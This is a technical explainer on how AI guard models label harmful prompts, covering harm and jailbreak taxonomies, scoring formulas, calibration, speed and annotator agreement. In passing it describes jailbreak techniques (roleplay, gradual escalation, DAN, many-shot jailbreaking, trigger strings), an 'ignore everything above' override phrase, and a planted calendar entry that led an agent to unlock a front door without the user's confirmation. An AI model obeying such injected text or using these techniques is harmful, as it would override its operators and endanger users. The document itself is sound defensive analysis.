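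A guard that assigned every applicable label would often return all three for a single command, and a monthly report that added up the labels would count that attack three times. GLiGuard is instead trained toward a single label, because GPT-4.1 assigned only one strategy to each unsafe prompt in the training data. The guard therefore has to learn to choose between labels that the definitions do not distinguish.

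Stepanov and Smechov draw a cleaner distinction between jailbreaks, which manipulate the prompt to get around the model's training, and prompt injections, which place instructions in third-party content. If GLiGuard used "prompt injection" only for instructions in third-party content and merged the other two labels, each of the two resulting labels would have its own cases.

"Policy evasion" has a similar problem because it covers any framing designed to avoid filters. The villain's letter counts as both policy evasion and roleplay, and most hypothetical or obfuscated requests would also count as policy evasion. The label could be useful for subtle rewording that fits no other label, but its definition does not limit it to those cases.

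The two exfiltration labels describe an attacker's aim. An attacker could try to obtain the hidden instructions through roleplay, a claim of authority or a direct question. In the Sapienza exercise, extracting parts of those instructions was one of the nine tasks, and the annotators recorded the technique separately. GLiGuard's list includes both aims and methods, so one prompt may correctly receive a label of each kind.

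None of the listed labels clearly covers cognitive overload, which appeared in 21% of the Sapienza conversations. An attack that hides its request in a long, distracting prompt would probably be labeled policy evasion.

### Attacks that take several turns

The definition of "multi-step attack" requires several turns, but GLiGuard processes each prompt independently. If a user begins with an innocent question and gradually moves towards a harmful one, GLiGuard might classify the last prompt as harmful, but its input contains no evidence of the escalation that the label describes unless someone includes the earlier turns.

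Zaratiana and colleagues acknowledge that some of the unsafe prompts GLiGuard missed were harmless by themselves and became harmful only in a conversation that the guard was not given. The developers would have to supply that conversation to the guard or remove the label, because a new definition would not solve the problem.

Gradual escalation is worth detecting. In the Sapienza exercise, students used it as their only technique in 36 conversations and succeeded in 12 (33%), compared with about 14% across the whole dataset, although 36 conversations are too few for a precise estimate. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that harm categories offer little help in detecting it, because the intermediate steps often look harmless and the harmful aim becomes explicit only late in the conversation. A strategy label could in principle give an earlier warning if the guard can read the preceding turns.

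AprielGuard accepts whole conversations and judges the last user message in that context. Its training texts are up to 32,000 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes). Its instructions list gradual escalation as one kind of attack, but the guard has no label for reporting it.

### Strategy labels in Opir and AprielGuard

According to Stepanov and Smechov, Opir's jailbreak labels include theft of secrets, obfuscation, social engineering, indirect prompt injection and attacks on the instruction hierarchy. The taxonomy divides indirect prompt injection by where the instruction was planted: a web page, document, email, calendar, image or code repository.

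This division is useful for a team that runs AI agents. In the GuardZoo example, where a planted calendar entry gave an outsider access to a front door, Opir's taxonomy has a label that points to the calendar. With GLiGuard's "prompt injection" label, the team would have to find the source itself. But Opir's named attack types do not include roleplay or hypothetical framing, which GLiGuard lists separately, so the villain's letter has no obvious place among them.

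Some of Opir's jailbreak labels describe a system's weaknesses rather than an attacker's methods. "Unsafe autonomy" and failures of monitoring can occur without an attack. If an agent deletes a customer's files because it misunderstood a request, a jailbreak label could lead investigators to look for an attacker when there was none.

AprielGuard has detailed lists of techniques but reports only "adversarial" or "non-adversarial". Its instructions describe 18 attack scenarios, and Kasundra and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks for the training data has 12 strategies in five groups: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalizing and stratagems. As with HaloGuard 1.0's subcategories, most of the detail helps produce or explain the data and does not appear in the output.

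Overlapping definitions matter much less in this design. AprielGuard's instructions mention roleplay under both hypothetical scenarios and harmful roles, but a prompt that fits either entry gets the same label. The drawback is that an operator who sees a sudden rise in adversarial prompts must read them to find out which technique is spreading.

Even this binary label has an unclear boundary. Kasundra and colleagues' example of a safe but adversarial prompt tells the model to ignore everything above and reply with a greeting. But they told the language model that wrote explanations for the training data that a manipulative request for something harmless is not adversarial. Their example there is a prompt that gives the model an alarming persona and then asks for the capital of the United States.

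The two examples can be reconciled, because the request for a greeting is an attempt to displace earlier instructions and the persona displaces nothing. But the written rule does not include that distinction, and both prompts would be non-adversarial under it. The rule gives the right result for the novelist whose villain writes to an invented character, but a company that uses it to learn when users are testing its chatbot's defences would miss some of the attempts.

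### "Jailbreak" as a harm category

Some developers put "jailbreak" in the same list as the harms, as IBM did in Granite Guardian. If a guard could return only one label from such a list for the villain's letter, it would have to choose between "violence", for the threat to the former partner, and "jailbreak", for the attempt to get around the safety training.

Granite Guardian checks for one risk at a time, so it doesn't have to choose between categories. According to Kasundra and colleagues, it identifies only one category in each evaluation and needs a separate run to detect jailbreaks. An operator who wants to check for jailbreaks, violence and profanity therefore has to run it three times.

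Multi-label classification would let a guard return both "jailbreak" and "violence" in one run. But a harm category normally means that a text is unsafe, so listing "jailbreak" among the harms would still imply that an attack is unsafe whatever it asks for. That policy may suit a chatbot with confidential instructions, where even a harmless override is a warning sign. It suits a creative-writing service less well, because a guard may mistake ordinary fiction for roleplay intended as a jailbreak.

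Prompt Guard 2 has no harm categories and labels each prompt "benign" or "malicious". The "malicious" label covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections, which may call for different responses. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak, but in the calendar example the user is the victim of someone else's instruction. A company that suspended accounts after repeated "malicious" labels could therefore punish the person whose calendar was tampered with.

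### How quickly a list goes out of date

Stepanov and Smechov warn that attack strategies change over time, which makes it hard to measure a guard's current performance, and they plan to keep updating their taxonomy. Narrow labels are the most likely to become outdated. AprielGuard's taxonomy, for example, includes regenerating a response and changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. These two labels apply only to products that give users those controls. The taxonomy also includes "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known group of jailbreak prompts.

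New combinations of old techniques are less of a problem if a guard can assign several labels. Giarrusso and colleagues describe DAN prompts as a mixture of fictional framing and goal conflict, so their taxonomy can describe these prompts without a special label. A list that allowed only one label per prompt would need a separate label for each combination, and fifty strategies can form 1,225 pairs alone. Combinations are also common in practice. In the Sapienza exercise, role play appeared 331 times as part of a combined attack.

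Broad families should also last longer than individual techniques. If somebody invents a new persona, using it will still be impersonation. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, fits into the data poisoning family. However, it was already known when the researchers drew up the families, so this fit does not show that the taxonomy can accommodate new techniques.

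The automatic triggers are a reason not to rely too much on the families. Giarrusso and colleagues separately labelled attacks that depended mainly on these triggers, and those attacks had the highest success rate of any group, at 12 out of 51. Such triggers may be strings of characters that a computer found by trial and error, with no persona, argument or story for an annotator to recognise. Yet the obfuscation family already includes short trigger phrases, some found automatically, so the reason for keeping this group separate is not entirely clear.

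A durable label can be too broad to do much to help a security team recognise a new prompt that is spreading among users. Impersonation, for example, applied to half of all attacks in the Sapienza exercise. Developers could keep the families fixed and revise the narrower labels beneath them, which would preserve long-term statistics and still let them name new techniques.

A better test would be to keep the families unchanged, collect attacks from a later period and count how many fit. Giarrusso and colleagues plan a second exercise with longer conversations and more automated attacks. It could serve as that test if they label the new conversations before changing the taxonomy.

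## How a guard assigns several labels at once

To assign several labels at once, some guards write the labels out as text, some answer a separate yes-or-no question about each category, and others compute a score for every label in a single pass. These designs differ in speed and in whether an operator can see a confidence score for each label.

### Writing the labels as text

Llama Guard generates its labels one token at a time, as a chatbot generates an answer. Inan and colleagues give it an input with four parts: whether to judge the user's messages or the main model's, the numbered categories with their descriptions, the conversation, and the output format. The guard outputs its verdict first. If the verdict is "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on the next line, separated by commas.

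Each token depends on the ones before it. Ignoring the commas, the probability that the guard answers "unsafe" and then lists categories A and B in that order is

P(unsafe) × P(A | unsafe) × P(B | unsafe, A)

where the bar means "given". If the guard writes "safe", it never reaches the categories, so a missed harm also loses its labels. The last factor is the probability of adding B to a list that starts with A, which isn't the probability that B applies to the text. To compute that, an operator would have to add up the probabilities of every list that contains B.

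To get a score for each category, Inan and colleagues run Llama Guard once per category, with only that category in the instructions. The score is the probability that the first token is "unsafe". Scoring all six categories therefore takes six runs.

Llama Guard's output format allows several codes, but its training prompts probably never had more than one each. Meta's annotators marked 7,228 of the 13,997 prompts as safe, and the counts for the six harm categories add up to exactly the remaining 6,769, which suggests that each unsafe prompt had one category. The model therefore had few, if any, examples from which to learn when to list more than one.

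The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a similar format. The generative version of Qwen3Guard writes its verdict, then the categories. For responses, it adds a line saying whether the main model refused. It has nine categories, one of which, "jailbreak", applies only to prompts. The villain's letter should get at least two: "Unethical Acts", which covers threats and harassment, and "Personally Identifiable Information". To label the training data, the team ran several language models and kept the category they predicted most often, which would exclude a category that only a minority of the models predicted.

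Because the labels arrive as text, other software has to extract them. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, reads Qwen3Guard's output with regular expressions (patterns that match expected wording). If a guard's output doesn't match the expected format, the operator needs a rule for whether to block the text being checked or let it through.

A second version of Qwen3Guard checks responses while the main model is still writing them. Two classifiers attached to its language model, one for the verdict and one for the harm category, give a new result after each token instead of generating labels as text.

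### One question per category

*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard from Google that checks one policy at a time. Its instructions contain the text, the definition of a single harm such as hate speech, and a question asking whether the text violates that policy. The guard has to start its answer with "Yes" or "No". To check a text for all six of its harm types, an operator runs ShieldGemma six times, once with each definition.

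The guard's score for each harm comes from the likelihoods of those two words:

P(violation) = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

Here LL is the log-likelihood of a word, and T and α are settings that pull the result towards 0.5 as they increase. Zeng and colleagues used T = 1 and α = 0 in their tests, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Yes", 0.2 to "No" and the rest to other words, the result is 0.75. With T = 2 it would be 0.63.

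The guard scores each harm separately, so a high score for one doesn't lower the score for another. In ShieldGemma's own test data, human raters found more than one harm in 141 of 1,829 unsafe examples, or about 8%. In GuardZoo, the share was 35%.

Granite Guardian uses the same yes-or-no format. A model can spread its answer over several spellings, such as "yes" and "Yes", so Padhi and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the variants among the most likely tokens.

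### Scoring every label in one pass

GLiGuard uses an encoder and generates no text. An encoder is a kind of language model that reads the whole input at once and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's context. That context can include all the other tokens in the input, not only the earlier ones as in a generative guard.

Zaratiana and colleagues put the names of the labels into the same input as the text. The input consists of:

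1. a marker that opens a task, followed by the task's name, such as "prompt safety classification";
2. each of the task's labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", with a label marker in front of it;
3. the same again for every other task, including harm categories and jailbreak strategies;
4. a separator;
5. the text that the guard should check.

After the encoder has read all this, the vector at the marker before "privacy violation" reflects the label's name, the villain's letter and the other labels. A small two-layer neural network converts that vector, e, into a score:

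s = W₂ ReLU(W₁e + b₁) + b₂

The W and b terms are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The same network scores every label in every task. A score can be any number, and a higher score means the label fits better.

GLiGuard then converts the scores into probabilities, with a method that depends on the task. The verdict has exactly one right answer, so the guard applies a softmax, which divides each label's share by the total for all labels in the task:

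pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Several harm categories or strategies can apply at once, so for these the guard applies a sigmoid to each score separately:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−sᵢ))

Suppose the villain's letter gets these scores for three of GLiGuard's harm categories:

| Label | Score | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Violence | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Self-harm | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

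For harm categories, GLiGuard returns every label with a sigmoid probability of at least 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero or more. Privacy violation and violence both pass. Under a softmax, the probabilities would have to add up to 1, and only privacy violation would be returned. Adding a fourth label with a score of 2.0 would cut the softmax probability of privacy violation from 0.60 to 0.38 for the same letter. The sigmoid probability of privacy violation would stay at 0.88 as long as its score did not change.

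Opir uses an encoder in much the same way. It computes one vector for the text and one for each label, and a scoring function compares the text vector with each label vector. Opir also applies a sigmoid to each harm category and each jailbreak label, with an adjustable threshold that defaults to 0.5.

### What the guard learns from single labels

During training, GLiGuard's scores for harm categories and strategies change so as to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss:

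L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is 1 if the label is among the gold labels and 0 otherwise. The loss treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and penalises confident mistakes most. If the gold labels for the letter are privacy violation and violence, the three terms are 0.13, 0.20 and 0.31, for a total of 0.64. If the annotator recorded only privacy violation, the term for violence rises from 0.20 to 1.70 and the total rises to 2.14. Training would then lower the violence score, even though violence was a correct label.

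GLiGuard's training data are likely to cause this, because GPT-4.1 assigned only one harm category to each unsafe text. Suppose the data contained many letters like the villain's, to which violence, PII exposure and privacy violation all apply, and GPT-4.1 chose each category for a third of them. If the guard could not predict which category a given letter had received, its loss would be lowest when it gave each of the three labels a probability of one third, which is below the threshold of 0.5.

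Real data will be less tidy, and the guard may generalise better than this from texts with only one kind of harm. The sigmoid allows the guard to return several labels, but whether it does so in practice still depends on the training data. Both Llama Guard and GLiGuard appear to have learned from examples with one category each.

### Weak labels and contradictory ones

When no label reaches 0.5, GLiGuard returns the one with the highest probability. In the case above, it would return only one of the three categories that fit the letter, as a single-label guard would.

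The rule can also produce a label that the guard's own scores suggest is wrong. Suppose a harmless text gets a probability of 0.40 for violence, 0.38 for "benign" and less for everything else. GLiGuard returns "violence", and an operator who sees only the labels can't tell whether the probability was 0.40 or 0.95. Under GLiGuard's override rule, such weak evidence may be enough to block the text. An empty list would describe the result more accurately, and an operator could treat it as "no category identified".

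GLiGuard can return "benign" together with a harm category because each label has its own sigmoid. For example, a text could get probabilities of 0.6 for "benign" and 0.7 for violence. This should be rare, because no text in the training data had both kinds of label. GLiGuard's override rule treats the combination as unsafe, but an operator could send these texts to a moderator instead, since the contradiction suggests that the classification is uncertain. Llama Guard's format avoids the problem because categories appear only after "unsafe".

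### Speed

The number of times a guard has to run depends on what the operator wants from it:

| Design | To name the categories | To get a probability for each category |
|---|---|---|
| Labels written as text | One run, generating several tokens | One run per category |
| One question per category | One run per category, generating one token each | The same runs |
| Encoder | One run, generating nothing | The same run |

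Zaratiana and colleagues timed GLiGuard against three generative guards on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. On a text of 64 tokens, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard-8B took 426, about 16 times as long. At 1,024 tokens, the times were 73 and 486 milliseconds.

GLiGuard's own developers ran this test, and they used different software for the two kinds of model. GLiGuard ran as a single pass in PyTorch, while the other guards used Hugging Face Transformers' standard text-generation function. Some results suggest that this software, rather than model size, accounted for much of the delay. Qwen3Guard-4B has half as many parameters as the 8B version but was hardly any faster, at 421 milliseconds. Its throughput also stayed at about 2.3 texts per second at every batch size, while the 8B version's rose from 2.5 to 19.

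Stepanov and Smechov got a smaller difference when they ran the generative guards on vLLM, software designed to serve language models quickly:

| | GLiGuard | Qwen3Guard-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 64 tokens | 11.2 ms | 88.5 ms |
| Time at 1,024 tokens | 29.0 ms | 91.3 ms |
| Texts per second at 64 tokens | 450 | 76 |
| Texts per second at 1,024 tokens | 43 | 65 |

GLiGuard was still about eight times as fast on short texts and three times as fast on long ones. But Qwen3Guard processed more long texts per second, which matters more to a company that checks a large backlog than to one that needs an answer before a chatbot replies. Stepanov and Smechov were also promoting their own guard. They didn't record the hardware in their log, so comparing times within their test is safer than comparing them between the two tests.

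ShieldGemma-27B took 85 milliseconds at 64 tokens in the GLiGuard test, despite being the largest model, because it generates a single word. If that time covers one question, asking all six in turn would take about half a second. Software could reduce the total by processing the text once and reusing the result, since ShieldGemma's instructions place the text before the policy.

### Probabilities and calibration

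An operator can set a separate threshold for each category only if the guard returns a probability for each. ShieldGemma, GLiGuard and Opir include these probabilities in their normal output, but a guard that writes a list of categories does not. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is a software library that gives developers access to many guards. Its documentation page *Taxonomy* lists "multi-label" output, with independent results for each category, separately from "categorical" output such as Llama Guard's codes.

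To use a probability at face value, an operator needs the guard to be well calibrated. If a guard gives 100 texts a probability of 0.8 for privacy violation, about 80 of them should really be privacy violations. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

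ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a guard makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 45 right (75%), and makes 40 with a confidence of 0.65 and gets 26 right (65%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0, or 12%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues measured the calibration of nine generative guards on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). Average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard, and they regard anything above 10% as poor. Several guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Even an accurate guard could be poorly calibrated, as on one set of jailbreak prompts where WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%.

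These figures cover only the safe-or-unsafe verdict, because the guards' harm taxonomies differed too much to compare their categories. They give a reason to distrust category probabilities but don't measure how inaccurate those probabilities are. They also predate GLiGuard and Opir. Zaratiana and colleagues noticed overconfident predictions in early experiments and added a term to GLiGuard's loss to counteract them, but they report only F1 scores and speeds, which don't show whether the term worked. The single-category training data could cause the opposite error for texts with several harms, by making each label's probability too low.

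An operator can correct some miscalibration after training. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant, chosen on labelled examples, before converting them to probabilities. Liu and colleagues found it more useful for responses. For prompts, they had better results with contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. It estimates a guard's bias from an input with no real content and then corrects for that bias.

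A badly calibrated guard can still rank texts well. Padhi and colleagues tested ShieldGemma-27B on ToxicChat and found an F1 of 0.177. Yet the area under its ROC curve was 0.880, so a randomly chosen unsafe text would score higher than a randomly chosen safe one 88% of the time. Zeng and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.729 for the same model and dataset after choosing the best threshold. Different instructions may explain part of the gap, but the high area under the curve suggests that much of it comes from the threshold. Zeng and colleagues advise operators to adjust the threshold to their own use.

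Setting a threshold for each category requires labelled examples of every category. With only ten privacy violations to test on, an operator can't tell whether 0.4 is a better threshold than 0.5. GLiGuard uses 0.5 for every task and benchmark. This avoids fitting thresholds to the test data, but 0.5 probably isn't the best value for every category.

### Adding a label

All three designs can take the definition of a new category as part of the input. For Llama Guard, an operator adds the definition to the numbered list, with two to four examples if available. Inan and colleagues trained the guard for this by shuffling the category numbers and leaving some categories out. When they removed every category that a text violated, they changed its gold label to "safe". This training was meant to teach the guard to follow the list in the input instead of memorising the category numbers.

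To add a category to ShieldGemma, an operator writes one more policy and asks the model one more question. The answers to the existing questions stay the same, so the operator has to test only the new one.

In an encoder, adding a label can change the results for the others. Each label's vector draws on the whole input, including the names of the other labels, so a new "gambling" label could move the "privacy violation" score from just above the threshold to just below it. An operator would therefore have to retest the full list after adding a label. GLiGuard's training included random changes to the label list, which should make the scores more stable. But Zaratiana and colleagues present the guard as a way to choose among the tasks and labels it already supports, and leave tests on other taxonomies to future work. Stepanov and Smechov, by contrast, say Opir can classify texts under any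 taxonomy an operator supplies.

The label names also take up space in an encoder's input. If each of Opir's 854 narrowest labels took five tokens, including its marker, the list alone would take 4,270 tokens. Stepanov and Smechov give Opir's maximum input length in training as 4,096 tokens in one place and 1,024 in another, and the list would exceed both. An operator who wanted the narrowest labels would have to run Opir several times with part of the list each time, or pick a broad category first and then offer only the labels beneath it.

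## Do annotators agree on the labels?

A guard model learns its categories from labelled examples, and testers score it against the same kind of labels. If two careful people would label a text differently, the text's gold label depends partly on who labelled it, and a guard can lose points for a reasonable answer. Agreement studies measure how often annotators differ.

### Raw agreement and kappa

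Raw agreement is the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high by luck when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators, A and B, each mark 6 of 100 prompts as unsafe:

| | B: unsafe | B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: unsafe** | 2 | 4 |
| **A: safe** | 4 | 90 |

They agree on 92 prompts, which looks good. But if each had picked 6 prompts at random, they would still have agreed on about 89, because most prompts would have been "safe" for both. Kappa corrects for this:

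κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here Pₑ is 0.06² + 0.94², or 0.887, so kappa is only 0.29. By a common convention, values from about 0.4 to 0.6 are moderate and 0.6 to 0.8 are substantial. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. For three or more, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, for which *JailMeter* (2026) gives the same formula.

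The two measures can rank real datasets differently. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people judged whether models' responses to several kinds of jailbreak were safe. They were unanimous on 92% of the responses to DAN prompts, with a kappa of 0.527. On responses to GCG, an attack that finds its prompts by automated search, they were unanimous 80% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.725. If all three people labelled every response, these figures imply that the less common label made up about 6% of the labels for DAN and 41% for GCG. Unanimity was easier to reach on the DAN responses because nearly all of them had the same label.

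### Agreeing on "unsafe" but not on the category

Suppose two annotators agree on which 50 of 100 texts are safe and which 50 are unsafe. They also label each unsafe text as either threats or harassment. Each annotator uses the two labels equally often, and they choose the same one for 30 of the 50 texts. Their kappa for the safe/unsafe verdict is 1. For the category, raw agreement is 60% and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.2.

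This can happen even when both annotators are careful. If many of the texts resemble the villain's letter, both labels apply to those texts, and each annotator has to leave one out.

Including the safe texts hides much of the disagreement over categories. If "safe" counts as a third category, raw agreement in the same example rises to 80% and kappa to 0.68. A published agreement figure for categories is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes safe texts.

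Allowing several labels removes the forced choice but makes agreement harder to define. If one annotator labels the letter as threats and privacy, and another adds harassment, they agree on two categories and disagree on one. A comparison that requires identical lists would count this as a complete disagreement. Identical lists also become less likely as taxonomies grow. With 15 categories, two annotators who agree on each one 97% of the time would produce identical lists for only 63% of texts, if their disagreements are independent.

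*Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same three pairs of annotators agreed much more on a yes-or-no question (kappa between 0.74 and 0.82) than on a five-part structured description of intent (between 0.08 and 0.25). That description isn't a harm taxonomy, so the result is only indirect evidence about agreement on harm categories.

### WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0

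The Allen Institute built the WildGuardMix dataset for WildGuard. For its test set, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, asked three annotators to judge each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 for whether the response was a refusal, 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether the response was harmful. The annotators therefore agreed only moderately on harm, even though these questions didn't ask them to identify the type of harm.

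Rao and colleagues used the majority label as the gold label and discarded items on which no two annotators agreed. Such items were possible because annotators could answer "unsure". Discarding them makes the gold labels more reliable but also removes some of the hardest cases from the test.

These kappas do not cover harm categories. WildGuardMix's 13 specific categories come from the plan for generating its prompts. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a category, its description and a narrow topic, and asked it to write requests that a model should refuse. A prompt generated for the violence category might also be discriminatory, but its assigned category would not show that.

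*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes category labels from a team of 12 people, who gave every item at least three annotations and agreed about 74% of the time. How good that is depends on the agreement expected by chance. If chance agreement were 50%, as with two equally common labels, kappa would be 0.48, and if it were 25%, kappa would be 0.65. A single overall percentage also can't show which categories the annotators confused.

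The share of texts with several labels depends partly on the annotators' instructions. Ghosh and colleagues told annotators to choose the smallest set of categories that fits and to avoid overlap where possible, but allowed three or four categories if the text required them. An annotator following these instructions could reasonably label the villain's letter "Threat" and "PII/Privacy" and leave out "Harassment" as redundant.

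Gold labels also depend on choices made after annotation, so two teams can derive different labels from the same human votes. Annotators could choose "Needs Caution" when there was too little context to decide. Ghosh and colleagues counted this label as safe in their experiments, but they note that a developer who wants a stricter guard could count it as unsafe. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) reused the Aegis 2.0 prompts, but took the majority verdict and treated ties as unsafe.

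Training the annotators also raises agreement. Aegis 2.0's annotation leaders checked samples two or three times a week, sent back corrections with explanations, and used common discrepancies as examples in group training. This makes the labels more consistent with NVIDIA's policy, but people not trained on that policy might agree less often.

### How GuardZoo settled its labels

GuardZoo's nine source datasets had different labels and annotators. The largest are Aegis 2.0 (9,219 texts), WildGuardMix (6,939), ToxicChat (4,984) and BeaverTails (4,425). Mo and colleagues matched overlapping categories across the sources to produce a list of 19, then merged some to reach 15. They considered the old labels too inconsistent to convert directly, so they had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku relabel every text.

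The three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 62% of the texts, and people settled the rest. Full agreement was a much stricter requirement for unsafe texts, because all three models had to choose the same list of categories out of 32,767 possible combinations, while a safe text needed only three "safe" verdicts. Unsafe texts were therefore probably overrepresented among the disputed ones. If the models had been unanimous on every text ultimately labeled safe, they would have been unanimous on only 4,096 of the 16,423 unsafe texts, or 25%.

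People decided the labels only for texts on which the three models disagreed, so an error that all three shared would have gone into the gold labels. For example, all three might have labeled a threat in a novel as a real one.

A data services company provided a core team of 20 to 30 human annotators from several regions. They had to pass an exam, and Mo and colleagues reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations before daily checks began. These measures should catch careless work, but Mo and colleagues report no kappa for the annotators, so it is unclear how often a second person would have settled a dispute the same way. Having two people independently label a random sample of all the texts, including the unanimous ones, would help measure how often annotators agree and how often unanimous labels are wrong.

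Requiring unanimity is only one way to combine labels. For the responses in Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues also used three language models, but they took the majority verdict and kept every category that any of the models had named. Suppose three annotators all call the villain's letter unsafe. The first labels it as threats, the second as threats and privacy, and the third as harassment. The gold categories depend on the rule:

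| Rule | Gold categories |
|---|---|
| All must agree, as in GuardZoo's first stage | None yet; a person decides |
| Majority vote on each category | Threats |
| Any annotator's label counts, as for Aegis 2.0's responses | Threats, privacy, harassment |

The last rule, which counts any annotator's label, gets all three right here, but it also keeps individual mistakes. If each annotator wrongly adds a particular category to 5% of texts, and their mistakes are independent, the last rule will wrongly add that category to about 14% of texts, and a majority vote to less than 1%. But a majority vote misses more real harms. If each annotator misses a category 30% of the time, a majority vote misses it about 22% of the time, and the last rule about 3%.

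### Does merging categories remove noise or information?

Mo and colleagues shortened GuardZoo's list by merging categories that often occurred together. Whether such a merger helps depends on why the categories co-occur.

Annotators may be unable to tell two harm categories apart. If one person calls a text hate speech and another calls it discrimination, and they would swap labels on a different day, merging the categories removes noise. But two distinct harms may also occur in the same text. For example, a fictional villain's letter might contain both a threat and a home address, and a merged category would hide one of them.

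Counting how often two labels occur together can't distinguish these situations. A better test would use the texts that have only one of the two labels. Suppose 100 texts are labelled hate speech and 100 discrimination, with 80 in both groups, which leaves 40 with just one label. If new annotators, working independently, agree on which label each of the 40 should have, the distinction is meaningful to them. If they agree no more often than chance, merging the two labels loses little information.

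A rise in agreement after the merger is not good evidence that the categories should be merged. In the earlier example, two annotators chose the same label, threats or harassment, for only 30 of 50 unsafe texts. Merging the two categories would raise their agreement to 100% because only one label would remain for those texts.

Some distinctions also matter because operators act on them. Ghosh and colleagues separated harassment from hate because they expected to moderate such categories separately for different customers. GuardZoo puts hate speech, discrimination and harassment in one category. It also has a single category for physical harm, weapons and drugs, so a threat against a former partner could share a label with a question about buying drugs.

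None of GuardZoo's 15 category names refers to a private person's data. The closest category covers sensitive information about organisations and governments. The home address in the villain's letter would probably fall under "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior", which also includes many things unrelated to privacy. WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, two of GuardZoo's sources, both have a category that covers personal privacy.

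### ATBench's agreement study

In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on separate aspects of the same case. Their benchmark contains 1,000 agent trajectories, which are complete records of an AI agent's conversation, tool calls and results. Each unsafe trajectory has one label each for the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm. Three graduate students with experience in agent safety independently labelled 50 unsafe trajectories, using the full definitions and annotation rules.

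The table compares their labels with the benchmark's. It also shows how many labels changed when five reviewers checked the whole dataset before its release.

| | Possible labels | Students' agreement with the benchmark | Labels changed in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | 84.7% | 64 |
| Failure mode | 14 | 67.3% | 67 |
| Harm | 10 | 84.7% | 34 |

The reviewers changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict for only 5 of the 1,000 trajectories, but they changed 165 detailed labels across 129 of the unsafe ones. The verdicts may have been easy to get right because the generator planned most of them in advance, often by writing a safe and an unsafe version of the same scenario. The reviewers were also correcting existing labels, and a plausible label is easy to accept, so their low correction rate for verdicts doesn't measure independent agreement.

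Annotators had more failure modes to choose from, which lowers the agreement expected by chance, but this doesn't fully explain why the students agreed less on failure mode. If every label were equally common, their agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.65 for failure mode and about 0.83 for each of the other two. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to failure modes with similar meanings.

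The rule of one label for each aspect probably contributes to disagreement too. For example, the assistant that obeyed a planted calendar entry and gave an outsider access to a user's front door made two mistakes. It acted without the user's confirmation and trusted a tool's output without checking it. ATBench has a failure mode for each, and annotators must choose the one most central to the chain of events, so two people could agree on everything that happened and still choose different labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single label can exclude other valid interpretations.

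The published percentages measure each student's agreement with the benchmark, not the students' agreement with each other. On failure mode, the first student matched the benchmark on 35 of the 50 trajectories and the second on 30, so the two could have agreed with each other on anywhere from 15 to 45. If both departed from the benchmark in the same way, its definitions or labels might need revision, but if they also differed from each other, the categories themselves would be hard to apply.

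The students' experience also limits what the study shows about ordinary moderators, who might find these categories harder. But ambiguous labels can explain only part of the models' difficulty with failure modes, since the best model tested got 16.5% right.

### How GLiGuard's training labels were made

GLiGuard was trained on WildGuardTrain, the training part of WildGuardMix. According to Rao and colleagues, most of the dataset's labels for prompt safety, response safety and refusal came from GPT-4, and those for real conversations came from OpenAI's moderation service, although Zaratiana and colleagues describe the labels as human annotations. When people checked 500 of the GPT-4-labelled items, their majority labels matched GPT-4's on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal.

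GPT-4.1 added only one strategy label and one harm category to each unsafe prompt. Safe texts automatically received the label "benign". Zaratiana and colleagues call this weak supervision and report no human check of the added labels.

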